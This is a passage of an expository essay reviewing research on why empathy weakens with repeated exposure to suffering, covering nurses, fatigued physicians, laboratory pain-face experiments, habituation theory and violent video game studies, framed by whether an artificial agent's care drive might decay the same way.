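# Why empathy weakens with repeated exposure, and whether an artificial care drive would decay in the same way

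## Empathy, care drives and what it means for them to weaken

Empathy is an everyday name for several responses to another person's feelings. People who repeatedly encounter suffering often come to feel less empathy. Observers report this in nurses and doctors, people who see much violence, and members of the public who follow a long or large disaster. Psychologists have proposed several explanations: habituation (responding less to a repeated stimulus, for reasons other than tired senses or muscles), learned control over one's own emotions, exhaustion, avoidance, and a poor feel for large numbers. Which explanation is right matters to patients and disaster victims, and to anyone who wants to build an artificial agent whose care for others rests on a built-in drive, since such an agent might inherit some of these weaknesses and escape others.

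A nurse on a surgical ward may be upset by her first patient in severe pain and think about him on the way home. With her thousandth, she may adjust the drip, say something kind and go to lunch. Perhaps she no longer sees the pain as clearly. Perhaps she sees it but feels less, or feels just as much concern without the alarm because she now knows what to do. She may also just be tired from a long shift.

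Cheng, Chen and Decety (2017), in *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns*, looked for such a change in 100 female nurses with between a few months and almost thirty years of hospital service. The nurses saw photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined the same person in pain, either in a hospital or at home. Nurses with longer service rated the hospital pain as less unpleasant (a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and less arousing (−0.25). The link is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how unpleasant they found the hospital pain. Ratings of pain at home had no detectable link with length of service, so the change does not look like general numbness.

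### Feeling as, feeling for, and wanting it to stop

Affective empathy means feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. Empathic concern, or compassion, is a warm concern for someone who suffers, with a wish to help. The social psychologist Daniel Batson has done the most to separate the two. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he argues that feeling for someone does not require feeling as they do. People feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, for example, who feels nothing. In his account, concern arises when someone perceives another's need and values their welfare for its own sake. The primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed in a reply, arguing that the other's situation becomes partly one's own and that concern grows out of this resonance. If de Waal is right, a nurse who stops resonating with her patients loses the source of her concern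 for them, whereas in Batson's account she can still feel it.

Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another's suffering. *Distress and empathy* (1987) lists adjectives such as alarmed, upset and worried under distress, and sympathetic, moved and tender under concern. A person can relieve distress by helping or by leaving, but only an improvement in the other person's condition satisfies concern.

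*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes an experiment on that difference by Batson and colleagues. Women watched on a monitor as a fictional young woman called Elaine appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks, and the experimenters asked them to take the shocks in her place. Some participants believed that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others believed that she did not. Some could leave if they refused, while others had to stay and watch. An easy exit reduced helping when Elaine seemed different from the participant, but not when she seemed similar, which the design assumes brings out concern. That is what one would expect if the women who thought Elaine was similar wanted her to be better off and were not merely trying to calm themselves. Batson admits that such tests can only rule out rival motives one by one, and that nobody can be sure of having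 thought of them all.

A care drive is a built-in process that makes another's need unpleasant, or its relief rewarding, and so moves an agent to help. Batson suspects that human concern for strangers is an extension of the drive to nurture one's own children. To test this, he and his colleagues gave women students a newspaper story about the rehabilitation of "Kayla", who was a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. Readers rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her, 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. How much Kayla resembled a creature that needs looking after predicted readers' concern better than how much she resembled them.

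Such a drive can work through discomfort or reward. *Why help others?* traces the discomfort version to Darwin, who thought that people relieve others' suffering partly to relieve their own painful feelings. An agent that helps only to end its own discomfort has no reason to help once it can get away, as the Elaine experiment illustrates, or once the discomfort has worn off.

### From need to help

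We can divide the process between perceiving someone's need and helping them into four steps, which makes it easier to identify where a decline occurs. This division is a simplification for sorting evidence, and no laboratory has established that the mind follows these steps in order.

1. Noticing: the nurse registers that the patient is in pain, and roughly how much.
2. Gain: a given sign of pain turns into a response in her, strong or weak.
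3. Weighing: she sets that response against what helping would cost in time, effort, risk or upset.
4. Acting: she helps or does not, with the skill and the means she has.

An example with invented numbers shows why the steps need separating. Suppose a nurse's urge to help is the need she notices multiplied by her gain, and she helps whenever that urge exceeds the burden of helping. If she notices a need of 6, her gain is 1 and the burden is 4, she helps. She stops if her gain drops to 0.6, which lowers the urge to 3.6, if the burden rises to 7, or if she notices only 3 of the 6. An onlooker could not tell these three cases apart. If her gain drops only to 0.8, the urge is 4.8, so she feels less but helps exactly as before.

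The chain borrows from a model of how one person judges another's pain, described in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007). The model splits the judgement into sensitivity, the ability to tell more pain from less, and response bias, the readiness to attribute pain at all. A nurse who always guesses two points too low on a pain scale has a strong bias and perfect sensitivity. Exposure seems to act mainly on bias. *Facial Expression Overrides Lumbopelvic Kinematics for Clinical Judgements about Low Back Pain* cites an earlier experiment in which people with much prior exposure to pain read painful faces as well as others did, but were less likely to judge that someone was in pain. In the chain's terms, their noticing was intact but something closer to gain was lower.

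Even that reading is open to doubt, because carers who see extreme pain daily may shift their idea of what extreme pain is. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* describes this explanation as popular. A nurse who has seen a hundred serious burns may rate a broken wrist 5 out of 10 when the patient rates it 8, because her scale has changed, even if her sympathy has not.

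A decline at the weighing step can occur even when people remain sympathetic. According to *What is Sympathy?*, sympathetic people in Batson's experiments tended to help even when they could easily walk away, as long as helping did not demand too much of them. On a ward with half the staff, helping demands more of every worker, however warm they are.

Whether someone acts can be a misleading sign of concern in both directions. Prkachin and colleagues list treatment, attention, validation, sympathy and doing nothing among the possible responses to a patient's pain. Less help can even be a sign of more concern. Batson describes work by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a quick benefit but, for some participants, also threatened long-term harm to the recipient. Among those participants, the ones the experimenters had led to feel concern helped less.

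### Repetition, numbers and workload

People use "fading" for at least three different things. One is a decline over months or years as the same kind of need recurs. If the decline lasts and changes how strongly the same need moves a person to act, it counts as drift. If it carries over to new cases, such as strangers outside the hospital, psychologists call it desensitization. The nurses in the study by Cheng and colleagues showed no sign of this carryover at home.

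Compassion fade is the tendency to feel or give less as the number of victims grows. It doesn't require repeated exposure, since someone reading the first appeal of her life can feel or give less when it is for ten thousand people instead of one. It therefore cannot explain why a nurse who meets her patients one at a time is moved less by the thousandth than by the first.

Workload and fatigue can also lower the response to other people's pain within a single night. In *Physicians prescribe fewer analgesics during night shifts than day shifts*, Choshen-Hillel, Sadras and colleagues (2022) tested 67 resident physicians in Jerusalem one morning, some near the end of a 26-hour shift and others just arriving. The tired doctors, who had slept about three hours, reacted less to pictures of people in pain (an average score of 6.01 against 6.84). They were about as accurate as the rested doctors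 at reading the feelings of people telling emotional stories on video. They also reported less willingness to prescribe painkillers in two invented cases, but those differences could have been due to chance.

The same team found firmer evidence on that last point in 13,482 emergency discharge notes of patients who had come in with pain. In the first set, from Jerusalem, doctors prescribed a painkiller to 39% of patients at night and 50% by day, although both groups rated their own pain almost identically. Prescriptions for other kinds of drug hardly differed, at 22% and 23%. Another set from the same hospital and one from Missouri showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Night patients were younger, and senior doctors worked mostly by day, so differences in patients and staff may explain part of the gap. After the team adjusted for the age and sex of patients and doctors, among other things,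 the odds of getting a painkiller were still about a fifth lower at night.

Such a fall does not require a thousand earlier patients. It also did not build up over a few nights in *Neonatal Pain Assessment After Night Shifts in NICU Professionals*, where the number of previous night shifts, never more than three in a row, had no effect on how staff rated newborns' pain.

### What the measures can miss

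Much of the evidence on declining empathy comes from questionnaires. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index asks people about their general tendencies and gives separate scores for several of them, including empathic concern and personal distress. *Heartfelt empathy?* points out that the index has no specific measure of shared feeling, so affective empathy could fall without much change in the scores. The index also doesn't measure how someone reacts to a particular person on a particular day. The Professional Quality of Life scale records how often carers have recently felt satisfaction from helping, burnout, or stress from other people's trauma, and groups the last two under the disputed label of compassion fatigue. An exhausted nurse can score badly on this scale while caring about patients as much as before.

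The Jefferson Scale of Empathy consists of 20 statements about patient care, which doctors rate from 1 to 7. Mizobe, Kataoka and colleagues (2019), in *A night on call or an overnight shift does not reduce residents’*, randomly assigned 260 Japanese residents to fill it in before or after a night's work, then swapped the groups eight weeks later. Median scores barely differed, at 110 before and 108 after in one comparison and 105 both times in the other. These results don't necessarily contradict the Israeli ones, because the two teams measured different things. A doctor can still believe that the patient's point of view matters while reacting less to the patient in front of him. Mizobe and colleagues also suspect that some residents answered as an ideal doctor would. Response rates fell from 94% before the night to 79% after it, and the most exhausted doctors may be the ones who did not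 return the form.

People's reactions to something concrete seem to predict how helpful they are better than questionnaires do. In *Situational assessment of empathy and compassion*, the feeling that people shared while watching videos was the stronger predictor, though some of the helping was hypothetical.

Bodily measures avoid the problem of people describing themselves too favorably. Eisenberg, Schaller and colleagues, in *Differentiation of Personal Distress and Sympathy in Children and Adults*, examined whether facial expression and heart rate, alongside self-report, could distinguish sympathy from personal distress. Brain scans are hard to interpret for a different reason. The anterior insula and midcingulate cortex respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's, and researchers long took this overlap as evidence of shared feeling. Cheng and colleagues report another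 interpretation, that these regions respond to whatever is striking or relevant. If so, a weaker signal in an experienced nurse may mean only that an injured hand no longer surprises her.

Another method compares a carer's rating with the patient's own. *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department* found that nurses rated the pain at 6.77 out of 10 on average, while patients rated it at 8.24. The gap is large, but it could arise because nurses miss signs of pain, respond less strongly to the signs they notice, or judge pain against a different standard. Helping and giving matter most to the person in need, but they are the hardest measures to interpret because they depend on every step from noticing to acting, as well as on hospital rules and which drugs are in stock.

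### Why experienced people are a poor guide to change

Most research on long exposure compares people with many years in a job to people with few, at a single point in time. Solomon, in *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, concluded from a review that greater clinical experience appears to go with greater underestimation of pain. Prkachin and colleagues cite a study of burn units in which the more experienced nurses were more likely to underestimate pain and the newer ones to overestimate it. These comparisons don't follow individual nurses through their careers, and the differences may partly reflect who has left the job.

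Suppose 100 nurses start work, half of whom react to pain at a level of 8 and half at 4, for an average of 6, and their individual reactions never change. Within ten years, 30 of the strong reactors leave because the work distresses them, but only 10 of the mild ones do. The remaining 60 average 5.3, so a researcher who compares them with this year's recruits will find a decline even though no nurse's reaction weakened. If the nurses who have grown numb are the ones who quit, the comparison can instead hide a real decline. According to the article on medical education, university students already underestimate pain, which suggests that training, or the choice of a medical career, accounts for part of what looks like the effect of long service.

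Both problems affect the study by Cheng and colleagues. Age and length of service correlated at 0.95, so their effects are almost impossible to separate, although the team cites earlier work with similar pictures in which ratings did not change with age. The more experienced nurses also reported less detachment from patients, a component of burnout, and the team acknowledges that burnt-out staff may change careers. If the nurses with the strongest reactions to pain in general had left, the veterans should have rated pain at home as milder too, and they did not. But selection could still have kept nurses who were good at staying calm in hospitals in particular.

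Following the same people over time is only a partial remedy. The Swedish survey reported in *Ethical value conflicts in healthcare and their effects on nurses' health* began with 1,817 nurses, but the analysis of change one year later covers only 965 of them, all of whom had stayed on the same unit. To learn whether the work weakens empathy, a researcher would also have to find and retest the nurses who left.

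## Habituation: how a response falls with repetition

If a nurse's thousandth patient in pain upsets her less than the first did, the simplest explanation is habituation, meaning that she has got used to the sight. Habituation is among the most basic forms of learning, and even worms with a few hundred neurons do it. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, give the example of a person who no longer notices the ticking of a bedside clock. According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, one proposed function of habituation is to stop animals from spending time and energy on responses that achieve nothing. Responding to a patient's pain usually does achieve something, so that response may not weaken in the same way as the response to a clock.

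### The features that define it

Thompson and Spencer drew up the standard list of features in 1966, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* reproduces its opening items for students. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008), in *Habituation Revisited*, brought the list up to date. Rankin and her co-authors, who study habituation in a wide range of species, had met in August 2007 to go through it. They changed few items substantially and added one, on habituation that lasts. These are the features that matter most for suffering:

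- The response falls with repetition, steeply at first and then more slowly, until it levels off.
- If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. This is spontaneous recovery.
- After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster each time.
- Frequent stimuli make the response fall faster than widely spaced ones.
- Weak stimuli make it fall faster than strong ones, and a very strong stimulus may produce no noticeable fall.
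- The fall carries over to similar stimuli and much less to different ones. Sharpless and Jasper played a tone of 500 cycles per second to sleeping cats until it no longer roused their brains. A tone of 600 cycles did not rouse them either, but one of 1,000 did.
- A strong new stimulus brings back the response to the old one, an effect called dishabituation. It wears off too if the new stimulus keeps coming.

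Rankin and colleagues' definition of habituation, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles, such as an ear becoming less sensitive to a sound or a leg becoming too exhausted to kick. An exhausted leg also recovers with rest, so reversibility alone can't distinguish habituation from fatigue, although *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses it to do so. The other features of habituation are better evidence. A strong stimulus produces a bigger kick and should tire the leg sooner, whereas habituation is faster for weak stimuli. If the leg kicks hard again after a loud bang, exhaustion didn't cause the decline.

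The same reasoning applies to a whole person. A doctor near the end of a 26-hour shift, like those Choshen-Hillel and colleagues tested, should react less to every patient, including one with an injury he has never seen before. But a doctor who has merely got used to broken wrists should react less to them and still be shaken by a crushed hand.

Habituation may also weaken rewards. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the same features to reinforcers, which are rewards that make an animal repeat an action. On that view, an animal works less hard for a reward as a session goes on. After a long break, it starts the next session working harder than it did at the end of the last one. If a care drive works by making another's relief rewarding, the pleasure of helping could fade over a day in the same way, even if seeing pain stayed just as unpleasant.

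### How the main theories explain the fall

The Russian physiologist Evgeny Sokolov developed his theory to explain the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. He proposed that the nervous system builds a model of past stimuli and compares each new stimulus with that model. A mismatch triggers the orienting response, and the better the match, the more strongly the nervous system inhibits it. Applied to suffering, this means that severe cases keep drawing attention only while they are unusual. A nurse on a burns unit would come to expect terrible burns, and they would hold her attention less, perhaps less than a milder injury of a kind she has never met. The theory concerns only attention, though, so she might still feel distress or concern for a patient whose burns no longer surprise her.

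Groves and Thompson based their theory on recordings from cats whose spinal cords were cut off from the brain. They found some neurons that responded less with each repetition and others that responded more at first and less later. They inferred that repetition weakens a direct pathway from stimulus to response, which produces habituation, and that stimulation can also raise general arousal through a separate system, which produces sensitization. The animal's response depends on the sum of the two. In an invented example, the direct pathway contributes 10, 8, 6 and 5 over four exposures, while arousal adds 0, 3, 4 and 2. The total response is 10, 11, 10 and 7, so it rises before it falls.

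This theory implies that early exposures to intense suffering may make a person more upset, and that their response falls only later or not at all. Because the arousal is general, a nurse who has just seen a terrible accident should also react more strongly to the next patient, even one with a sprained ankle.

Allan Wagner explained habituation in terms of memory and expectation. In his model, a stimulus produces a response by activating its representation in short-term memory. If the stimulus recurs before that activation has decayed, it cannot activate the representation at full strength, so the response is weaker. This explains why the response falls in the short term and recovers after a pause. The representation also becomes linked to the surroundings in which the stimulus occurs. When the person returns to the same place, the surroundings bring the stimulus to mind in advance, so the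 response is weak from the start. In a new place, nothing brings the stimulus to mind, so the response returns.

Wagner's model therefore implies that even severe suffering moves people less where they expect it. A nurse who stays calm beside a bleeding patient on the ward could be badly shaken by the same wound at a bus stop. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Nurses with longer service rated pain in hospital, but not pain at home, as less unpleasant, although age and selection make that result hard to interpret. The model also implies that cases in quick succession should dull the response most at the time, while spaced cases should produce a more lasting fall, because each has longer to become linked with its surroundings. By this reasoning, one crowded night in an emergency department would reduce a nurse's response less lastingly than years of seeing a few cases a day.

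Animal studies give the idea some support. Rats stop licking when they hear another rat squeal in distress, and Dissegna and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and Hammond that used this response. The rats got used to the squeal, but only in the place where they had heard it. With an artificial sound that had similar acoustic features, the lasting fall in response was not specific to the place. Perhaps animals form stronger links between a signal and its surroundings when the signal matters more to them.

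There is little evidence in people that habituation depends on the surroundings. Turatto and colleagues showed that a flashing distractor stopped capturing people's attention, but did so again when the background picture changed from countryside to an industrial landscape. Two older studies measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat, and found that a change of surroundings made no difference. Skin conductance is probably closer to an emotional response than attention to a flash is, so the positive result deserves limited weight.

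An unfamiliar place can also alarm an animal in these experiments and make it react more strongly to everything. A rat that startles again in a new cage may still be fully habituated to the sound. Many researchers now let animals explore the new place before the test. The same doubt would apply to the nurse at the bus stop, who has reasons to be alarmed that are unrelated to habituation, such as being off duty without equipment or colleagues.

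Hall and Rodríguez recently proposed that the response to a repeated stimulus weakens because nothing follows the stimulus. If they are right, someone who can only watch a stranger's pain on a screen should respond less and less. The response of a nurse who sees pain and then gives a drug that relieves it should weaken less, because she has learned that something follows the pain. None of these theorists was writing about compassion, so these predictions extend their ideas, and nobody has shown that compassion behaves this way.

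### A worked example: why the response need not fall to zero

The effect of repetition on a response depends as much on how the response recovers as on how it falls. The following example uses invented rates to show how the two combine. Suppose a nurse's gain, or responsiveness to a given need, starts at 1. It falls by 10% with each patient in pain, she sees eight such patients a day, and half of the lost gain returns overnight.

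After eight patients her gain is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 0.43. She has lost 0.57 and recovers half of it, so she starts the second day at 0.72. The days then run as follows:

| Day | Gain in the morning | Gain in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Long run | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The fall stops because a smaller gain loses less each day and recovers more each night. If the morning gain is *m*, the evening gain is 0.43*m*, and the next morning's gain is halfway between that and 1, which is (1 + 0.43*m*)/2. The morning gain stops falling when this equals *m*, so *m* = 1/(2 − 0.43), or about 0.64.

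If she saw four patients a day instead of eight, her gain would settle at 0.74 in the morning and 0.49 in the evening. If she still saw eight but recovered only a tenth of the loss overnight, it would settle at 0.16 and 0.07, which is close to indifference. So two nurses with the same caseload and the same fall per patient could end up with very different gains because one recovers better between shifts.

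In the earlier invented example, a nurse helped when her urge to help, the need multiplied by her gain, exceeded the burden of helping. With a need of 6 and a burden of 4, she would help the first four patients on her first day. Once her gain had settled, she would help nobody, because even the first patient of the morning would produce an urge of only 3.8. If the burden dropped to 3, she would help the first three patients every day.

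After a week's holiday, her gain would be back above 0.99, and her next patient would affect her almost as much as her first. Habituation produces drift only if some of the loss remains after rest, so this fall isn't drift. The listed features allow for a lasting loss, since the response falls faster after each round of recovery and some habituation lasts, but the example leaves both out. It also treats every patient alike, though severe cases might lower the nurse's gain less than mild ones, or even raise it.

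### Experiments with faces and hands in pain

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of who stays in nursing and who leaves, because researchers can assign ordinary people to see pain or not. In early experiments, Prkachin and his colleagues showed some people faces in intense pain and others a blank screen, then asked everyone to detect pain in very short clips. People who had seen the pained faces were less willing to say that someone was in pain, though they could tell whether pain was present as well as before.

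Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016) extended this to more deliberate judgements in *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*. Mathieu Grégoire's doctoral thesis, *Corrélats comportementaux et neuronaux de l'exposition répétée à la douleur d'autrui* (2016), contains the full account. The team recruited 30 adults, none of them health professionals or relatives of people with chronic pain. In each of 108 trials, participants first watched a clip, almost five seconds long, of a real patient with an injured shoulder. One group always saw patients moving the injured shoulder, with faces showing intense pain. The other group saw the same patients moving the healthy shoulder, with neutral faces. A few seconds later, everyone saw a still picture of a different patient and rated that patient's pain on a scale from no pain to the worst imaginable, which the team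 converted to 0 to 100.

After the team excluded two people with unusually low ratings, the group that kept seeing intense pain rated the pained faces at 46.6 on average, against 59.1 for the other group. Its ratings were lower for both mild and strong expressions. The 12.5-point difference is large, about the size of the typical difference between two people in the same group, but each group had only 14 people.

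A second experiment, with 60 new participants, used clips of actors and added a group who saw frightened faces. Again, the people who had seen pain gave lower ratings than those who had seen neutral faces. Those who had seen fear did not differ reliably from either group. After the team excluded ten people, each group had only 16 or 17, too few to show whether fear had the same effect as pain or no effect. If seeing fear does dull the judgement of pain, the effect may come from threatening or unpleasant faces in general.

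In these experiments, participants' ratings of the intensity of someone else's pain fell. The team didn't ask how upset participants felt or whether they wanted to help. A simpler explanation for the lower ratings than a loss of sympathy is that a grimace looks mild just after a worse one. Grégoire and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have changed how they used the scale. Every group in both experiments also saw other faces before rating the pictures, so neutral clips may have made the next pained face look worse. That would produce the same gap between the groups even if the painful clips had no effect.

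Brain scans might show whether anything besides the ratings changes. For his thesis, Grégoire repeated the first experiment with 30 people in a scanner. The exposed group again gave lower ratings, 31.0 against 44.0. When they looked at pained faces, several brain regions were also less active, including the anterior insula, which often responds to other people's pain. But part of the insula was less active when they looked at neutral faces too, so the reduction was not confined to pain, and people with weaker brain responses did not tend to give lower ratings. The scans show that repeated exposure to pain changes how the brain responds to faces, but they don't explain the lower ratings.

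In *Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions*, Coll, Grégoire and colleagues (2016) recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which tracks the timing of brain responses closely. People who had seen intense pain were again less inclined to judge moderate expressions as painful. The N170, an early brain wave linked to face perception, did not change with exposure. The late positive potential, a later and slower wave that tends to be larger for emotionally important pictures, was relatively smaller. These results fit the idea that people still see the expression but that it stands out less, although the researchers inferred this from the waves and did not ask participants.

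### When the ratings stay the same

Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, found almost the reverse of Grégoire's result with ratings. They reanalyzed scans of 62 students who had looked at 64 photographs of hands in 128 trials over about 40 minutes. In half of the pictures a device pressed painfully on a finger, and in the other half the pressing part was missing. After each picture the students rated the pictured person's pain from 0 to 10.

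The students' pain ratings fell by an average of only 0.08 points from one quarter of the session to the next, which could have been chance. The brain's extra response to painful pictures, compared with harmless ones, fell in parts of the insula and cingulate cortex and in several other areas. Most of these areas lay slightly behind those that studies of empathy for pain usually report, so the result doesn't show that the core of the brain's empathic response weakened. Students whose pain ratings did fall tended to show a larger fall in the right insula's response.

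The two sets of ratings may differ partly because every painful photograph in the study by Preis and colleagues showed the same pressure on the same finger, so the students saw no worse pain that could shift their standard. Preis and colleagues suggest that the students decided early on how much the device hurt and kept that opinion. They add that ratings of how unpleasant the pain was, rather than how strong, might have fallen. The study reported no ratings of the students' own feelings, so the fall in brain activity could reflect less feeling, less effort to judge a familiar picture, or both.

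The response in the left insula fell less in students who said that they were prone to personal distress, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. If the insula does track distress here, repetition may give the least relief to the people who most need it. Half of the students had felt the device's painful pressure themselves before the scan, but this made no difference to the fall in the regions associated with empathy.

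Other evidence suggests that responses sometimes rise with exposure. Göller (2024) builds on earlier findings that seeing faces in pain can strengthen a person's own responses to pain, including their facial expression. This is closer to sensitization, although it concerns the viewer's own pain and not their sympathy for others. A study in Grégoire's thesis also found that people living with a partner in chronic pain did not underestimate the partner's pain, and saw some pain even in neutral faces. But daily exposure to a loved one is different from seeing a series of strangers on a screen, and concern for the partner may matter more than repetition.

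The experiments therefore give little support to the spillover that Groves and Thompson's theory implies for intense suffering. If watching severe pain had aroused the participants and made them react more to whatever came next, Grégoire's exposed group should have rated the later faces higher, but they rated them lower. However, ratings may be a poor measure of arousal, and brief silent clips of strangers' shoulder exercises are far less intense than a terrible accident.

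### Did anyone test for habituation?

A lower response after repetition is only the first item on the list, and fatigue or boredom can also cause it. Preis and colleagues tracked the decline within the same people and subtracted their response to harmless pictures, so a general loss of interest can't fully explain the result. Grégoire and colleagues compared the average ratings of separate groups. They did not report whether the exposed group's ratings fell from one block of trials to the next, so their results show a difference after exposure but not the gradual decline that defines habituation.

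None of these teams reported testing for recovery. In Grégoire's experiments, participants saw a new clip of intense pain a few seconds before every rating, so the effect could have vanished before they left the room. Preis and colleagues stopped measuring when the scan ended. The results therefore don't show whether participants were any less sensitive to pain the next morning. Such exposure could explain a change over a career only if the effect lasted from one day to the next.

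The evidence on specificity is also incomplete. The lower ratings in Grégoire's work carried over from some patients' faces to others', as expected if people get used to a kind of stimulus. But the experiments included no different kind of suffering, such as grief, and the comparison with fear was inconclusive. Preis and colleagues showed only left hands under the same device, and they note that more varied pictures might have produced a different decline. Neither team inserted a startling picture to see whether the response to the old ones came back.

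A better experiment would have people watch others in pain for an hour, ask how they feel as well as how bad the pain looks, and test them again after a day and after a week. Some of the later tests would show a new kind of suffering, and some would take place in a different room. Half of the viewers would also have a button that relieves the patient's pain. Participants in the existing studies could not help the people they saw. If Hall and Rodríguez are right about why responses fade, a response to suffering should fade fastest when the viewer cannot help, so these studies may exaggerate how much it fades in people who can.

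## Violence in games, films and neighbourhoods: does a dulled response carry over?

In the laboratory, people who watched a series of strangers in pain judged the next stranger's pain to be milder, at least for a few seconds. Researchers who study violent entertainment make the bolder claim that getting used to bloodshed in games and films desensitizes people to real victims, so that they respond less to them and help them less. If they are right, a teenager could lose some of his concern for others without ever meeting anyone who was badly hurt.

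They argue that repeated violent content lowers the arousal that violence normally causes, which weakens concern for real victims and makes people slower or less likely to help. *Desensitized gamers?*, a study of adolescents' reactions to pain, describes a similar sequence that ends in less helpful and more antisocial behavior. The step from lower arousal to weaker concern is the most doubtful, because arousal at the sight of violence is close to personal distress, and in Batson's account a person can want a victim to be better off without being upset himself.

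### Reactions straight after a game

Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007), in *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization*, had people play one of eight games, some violent and some not, for 20 minutes and then watch scenes of real violence. Heart rate and skin conductance rose less in those who had played a violent game. People can't easily fake these reactions, so this is better evidence than a questionnaire. But the footage may also have seemed mild by contrast with the violent game, as a grimace does after a worse one.

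Other researchers have recorded the P300, an electrical brain wave that starts about a third of a second after something appears and is larger when the thing matters more to the viewer. Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir (2006), in *Chronic violent video game exposure and desensitization to violence*, found that people who often played violent games had a smaller P300 to violent pictures. Those with a smaller P300 also behaved more aggressively, even after the team allowed for how aggressive they were by temperament. According to the announcement *Violent video games desensitize players to real-world violence* (2005), the players responded normally to other unpleasant pictures. But they had chosen to play these games, and people who already react mildly to violence may enjoy them more.

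Engelhardt, Bartholow and colleagues (2011), in *This is your brain on violent video games*, tried to separate the effect of playing violent games from existing differences between people who play them and people who don't. From a pool of more than 2,000 students, they picked 35 who played violent games a lot and 35 who played them little or not at all, then randomly assigned these 70 to play a violent or a nonviolent game for 25 minutes. Afterwards the students looked at pictures, some neutral (a man on a bicycle) and some violent (a man holding a gun in another man's mouth).

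Among the students with little experience, those who had just played a violent game had a smaller P3 to the violent pictures, at 11.9 microvolts against 15.4. This is a large gap, at 0.85 standard deviations. The experienced players had a small P3 whichever game they had played. They averaged 8.4 microvolts, against 13.6 for the inexperienced students, a gap of 1.30 standard deviations. The team acknowledges that either years of play had already dulled their response, or something else about them produced both the small P3 and the taste for violence.

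Ellwood (2022), in *People who frequently play violent video games like Call of Duty*, describes a similar experiment by Ewa Międzobrodzka and colleagues with 56 male students. The students judged pictures of hands, some of them in painful situations, such as a hand caught in a door. Then they played Call of Duty, a game in which the player shoots enemies from a soldier's viewpoint, for 40 minutes and judged the pictures again. Before the game, the 15 students who never played violent games had a larger P3 to painful pictures than to harmless ones, but the 14 who played most, for more than 8.75 hours a week, did not. After the game, the non-players' response to painful pictures had fallen, while the heavy players' response had not changed.

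Międzobrodzka and colleagues suggest that players learn to suppress empathy because it gets in the way of playing well, which would be learned control rather than habituation. But everyone in the experiment played the violent game, so the non-players' response may have fallen because they were repeating the same picture task. The two groups did not differ in general empathy or physical aggressiveness, which makes selection a less likely reason for their initial difference, but the comparison is weak because each group had only about 15 people.

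Other teams have found no dulling. For *Violent video games and the P300* (2021), researchers recorded the brain responses of 87 players and non-players of violent games before and after a violent game, and found no evidence of neural desensitization. In *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017) scanned 18 players and 17 non-players as they looked at painful scenes, and the groups' brain responses did not differ significantly. They concluded that the desensitizing effect is overrated, but with so few people they could easily have missed a modest difference.

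### From a weaker reaction to less help

Most of these researchers measured only the body's reaction, but Engelhardt and colleagues also measured aggression. Their participants believed they were competing with someone in another room to press a button fastest, and that the loser of each round would hear a blast of noise. Before each round, they chose how long and how loud the opponent's blast would be, up to about the volume of a fire alarm. The team analyzed only the first choice, because afterwards people mostly copied what they thought the opponent had done to them. Those who had played a violent game chose harsher blasts, by an average of 0.70 standard deviations.

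Among the inexperienced students, those with a smaller P3 gave harsher blasts, and the smaller P3 statistically accounted for much of the game's effect on aggression. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a dulled response changes behavior. However, the team varied the game, not the brain response, so a lingering mood from the game could have caused both changes.

The experienced players are a problem for the theory. Their P3 response to violence was by far the smallest, yet they were not reliably more aggressive than the inexperienced students. The violent game raised their aggression about as much as it did the others' without lowering their P3 any further, so something other than a drop in P3 must have caused the increase. Choosing to hurt an opponent is also different from failing to help a victim, and a person might do either without the other.

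Bushman and Anderson (2009), in *Comfortably Numb*, tested helping directly. According to the University Record's *Violent media numb viewers to pain of others*, 320 college students played a violent or a nonviolent game for about 20 minutes. A few minutes later, while filling in a long questionnaire, they overheard a staged fight that left someone groaning with a sprained ankle. Players of a violent game took 73 seconds on average to help, against 16 seconds for the others, according to University of Michigan figures that Piippo (2009) quotes in *Violent video games movies numb people*. These averages don't show how many people helped at all, but a gap of almost a minute could matter to someone badly injured.

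The students who had played a violent game were also less likely to say they had heard the fight, and those who had heard it thought it less serious. These changes come early in the four steps from need to help, at noticing the need and judging its size. After 20 minutes of gunfire, a scuffle in the corridor may not stand out. So the experiment shows that students helped less after violent play, but not that they cared less about a victim whose injury they had recognized.

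Bushman and Anderson's other experiment took place outside a cinema, where a young woman with an injured ankle struggled to pick up her crutches. Filmgoers choose their own films, and people who like violent ones might be less helpful to begin with. To check for this, the researchers staged the scene before some showings and after others. People were slower to help only after watching a violent film, not on their way in to see one, so a difference in character between the audiences can't explain the result. But the test came minutes after the film, and National Geographic's *Violent films and games delay people from helping others* notes that both experiments used short and specific exposures.

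### Two weeks of killing, tested a day later

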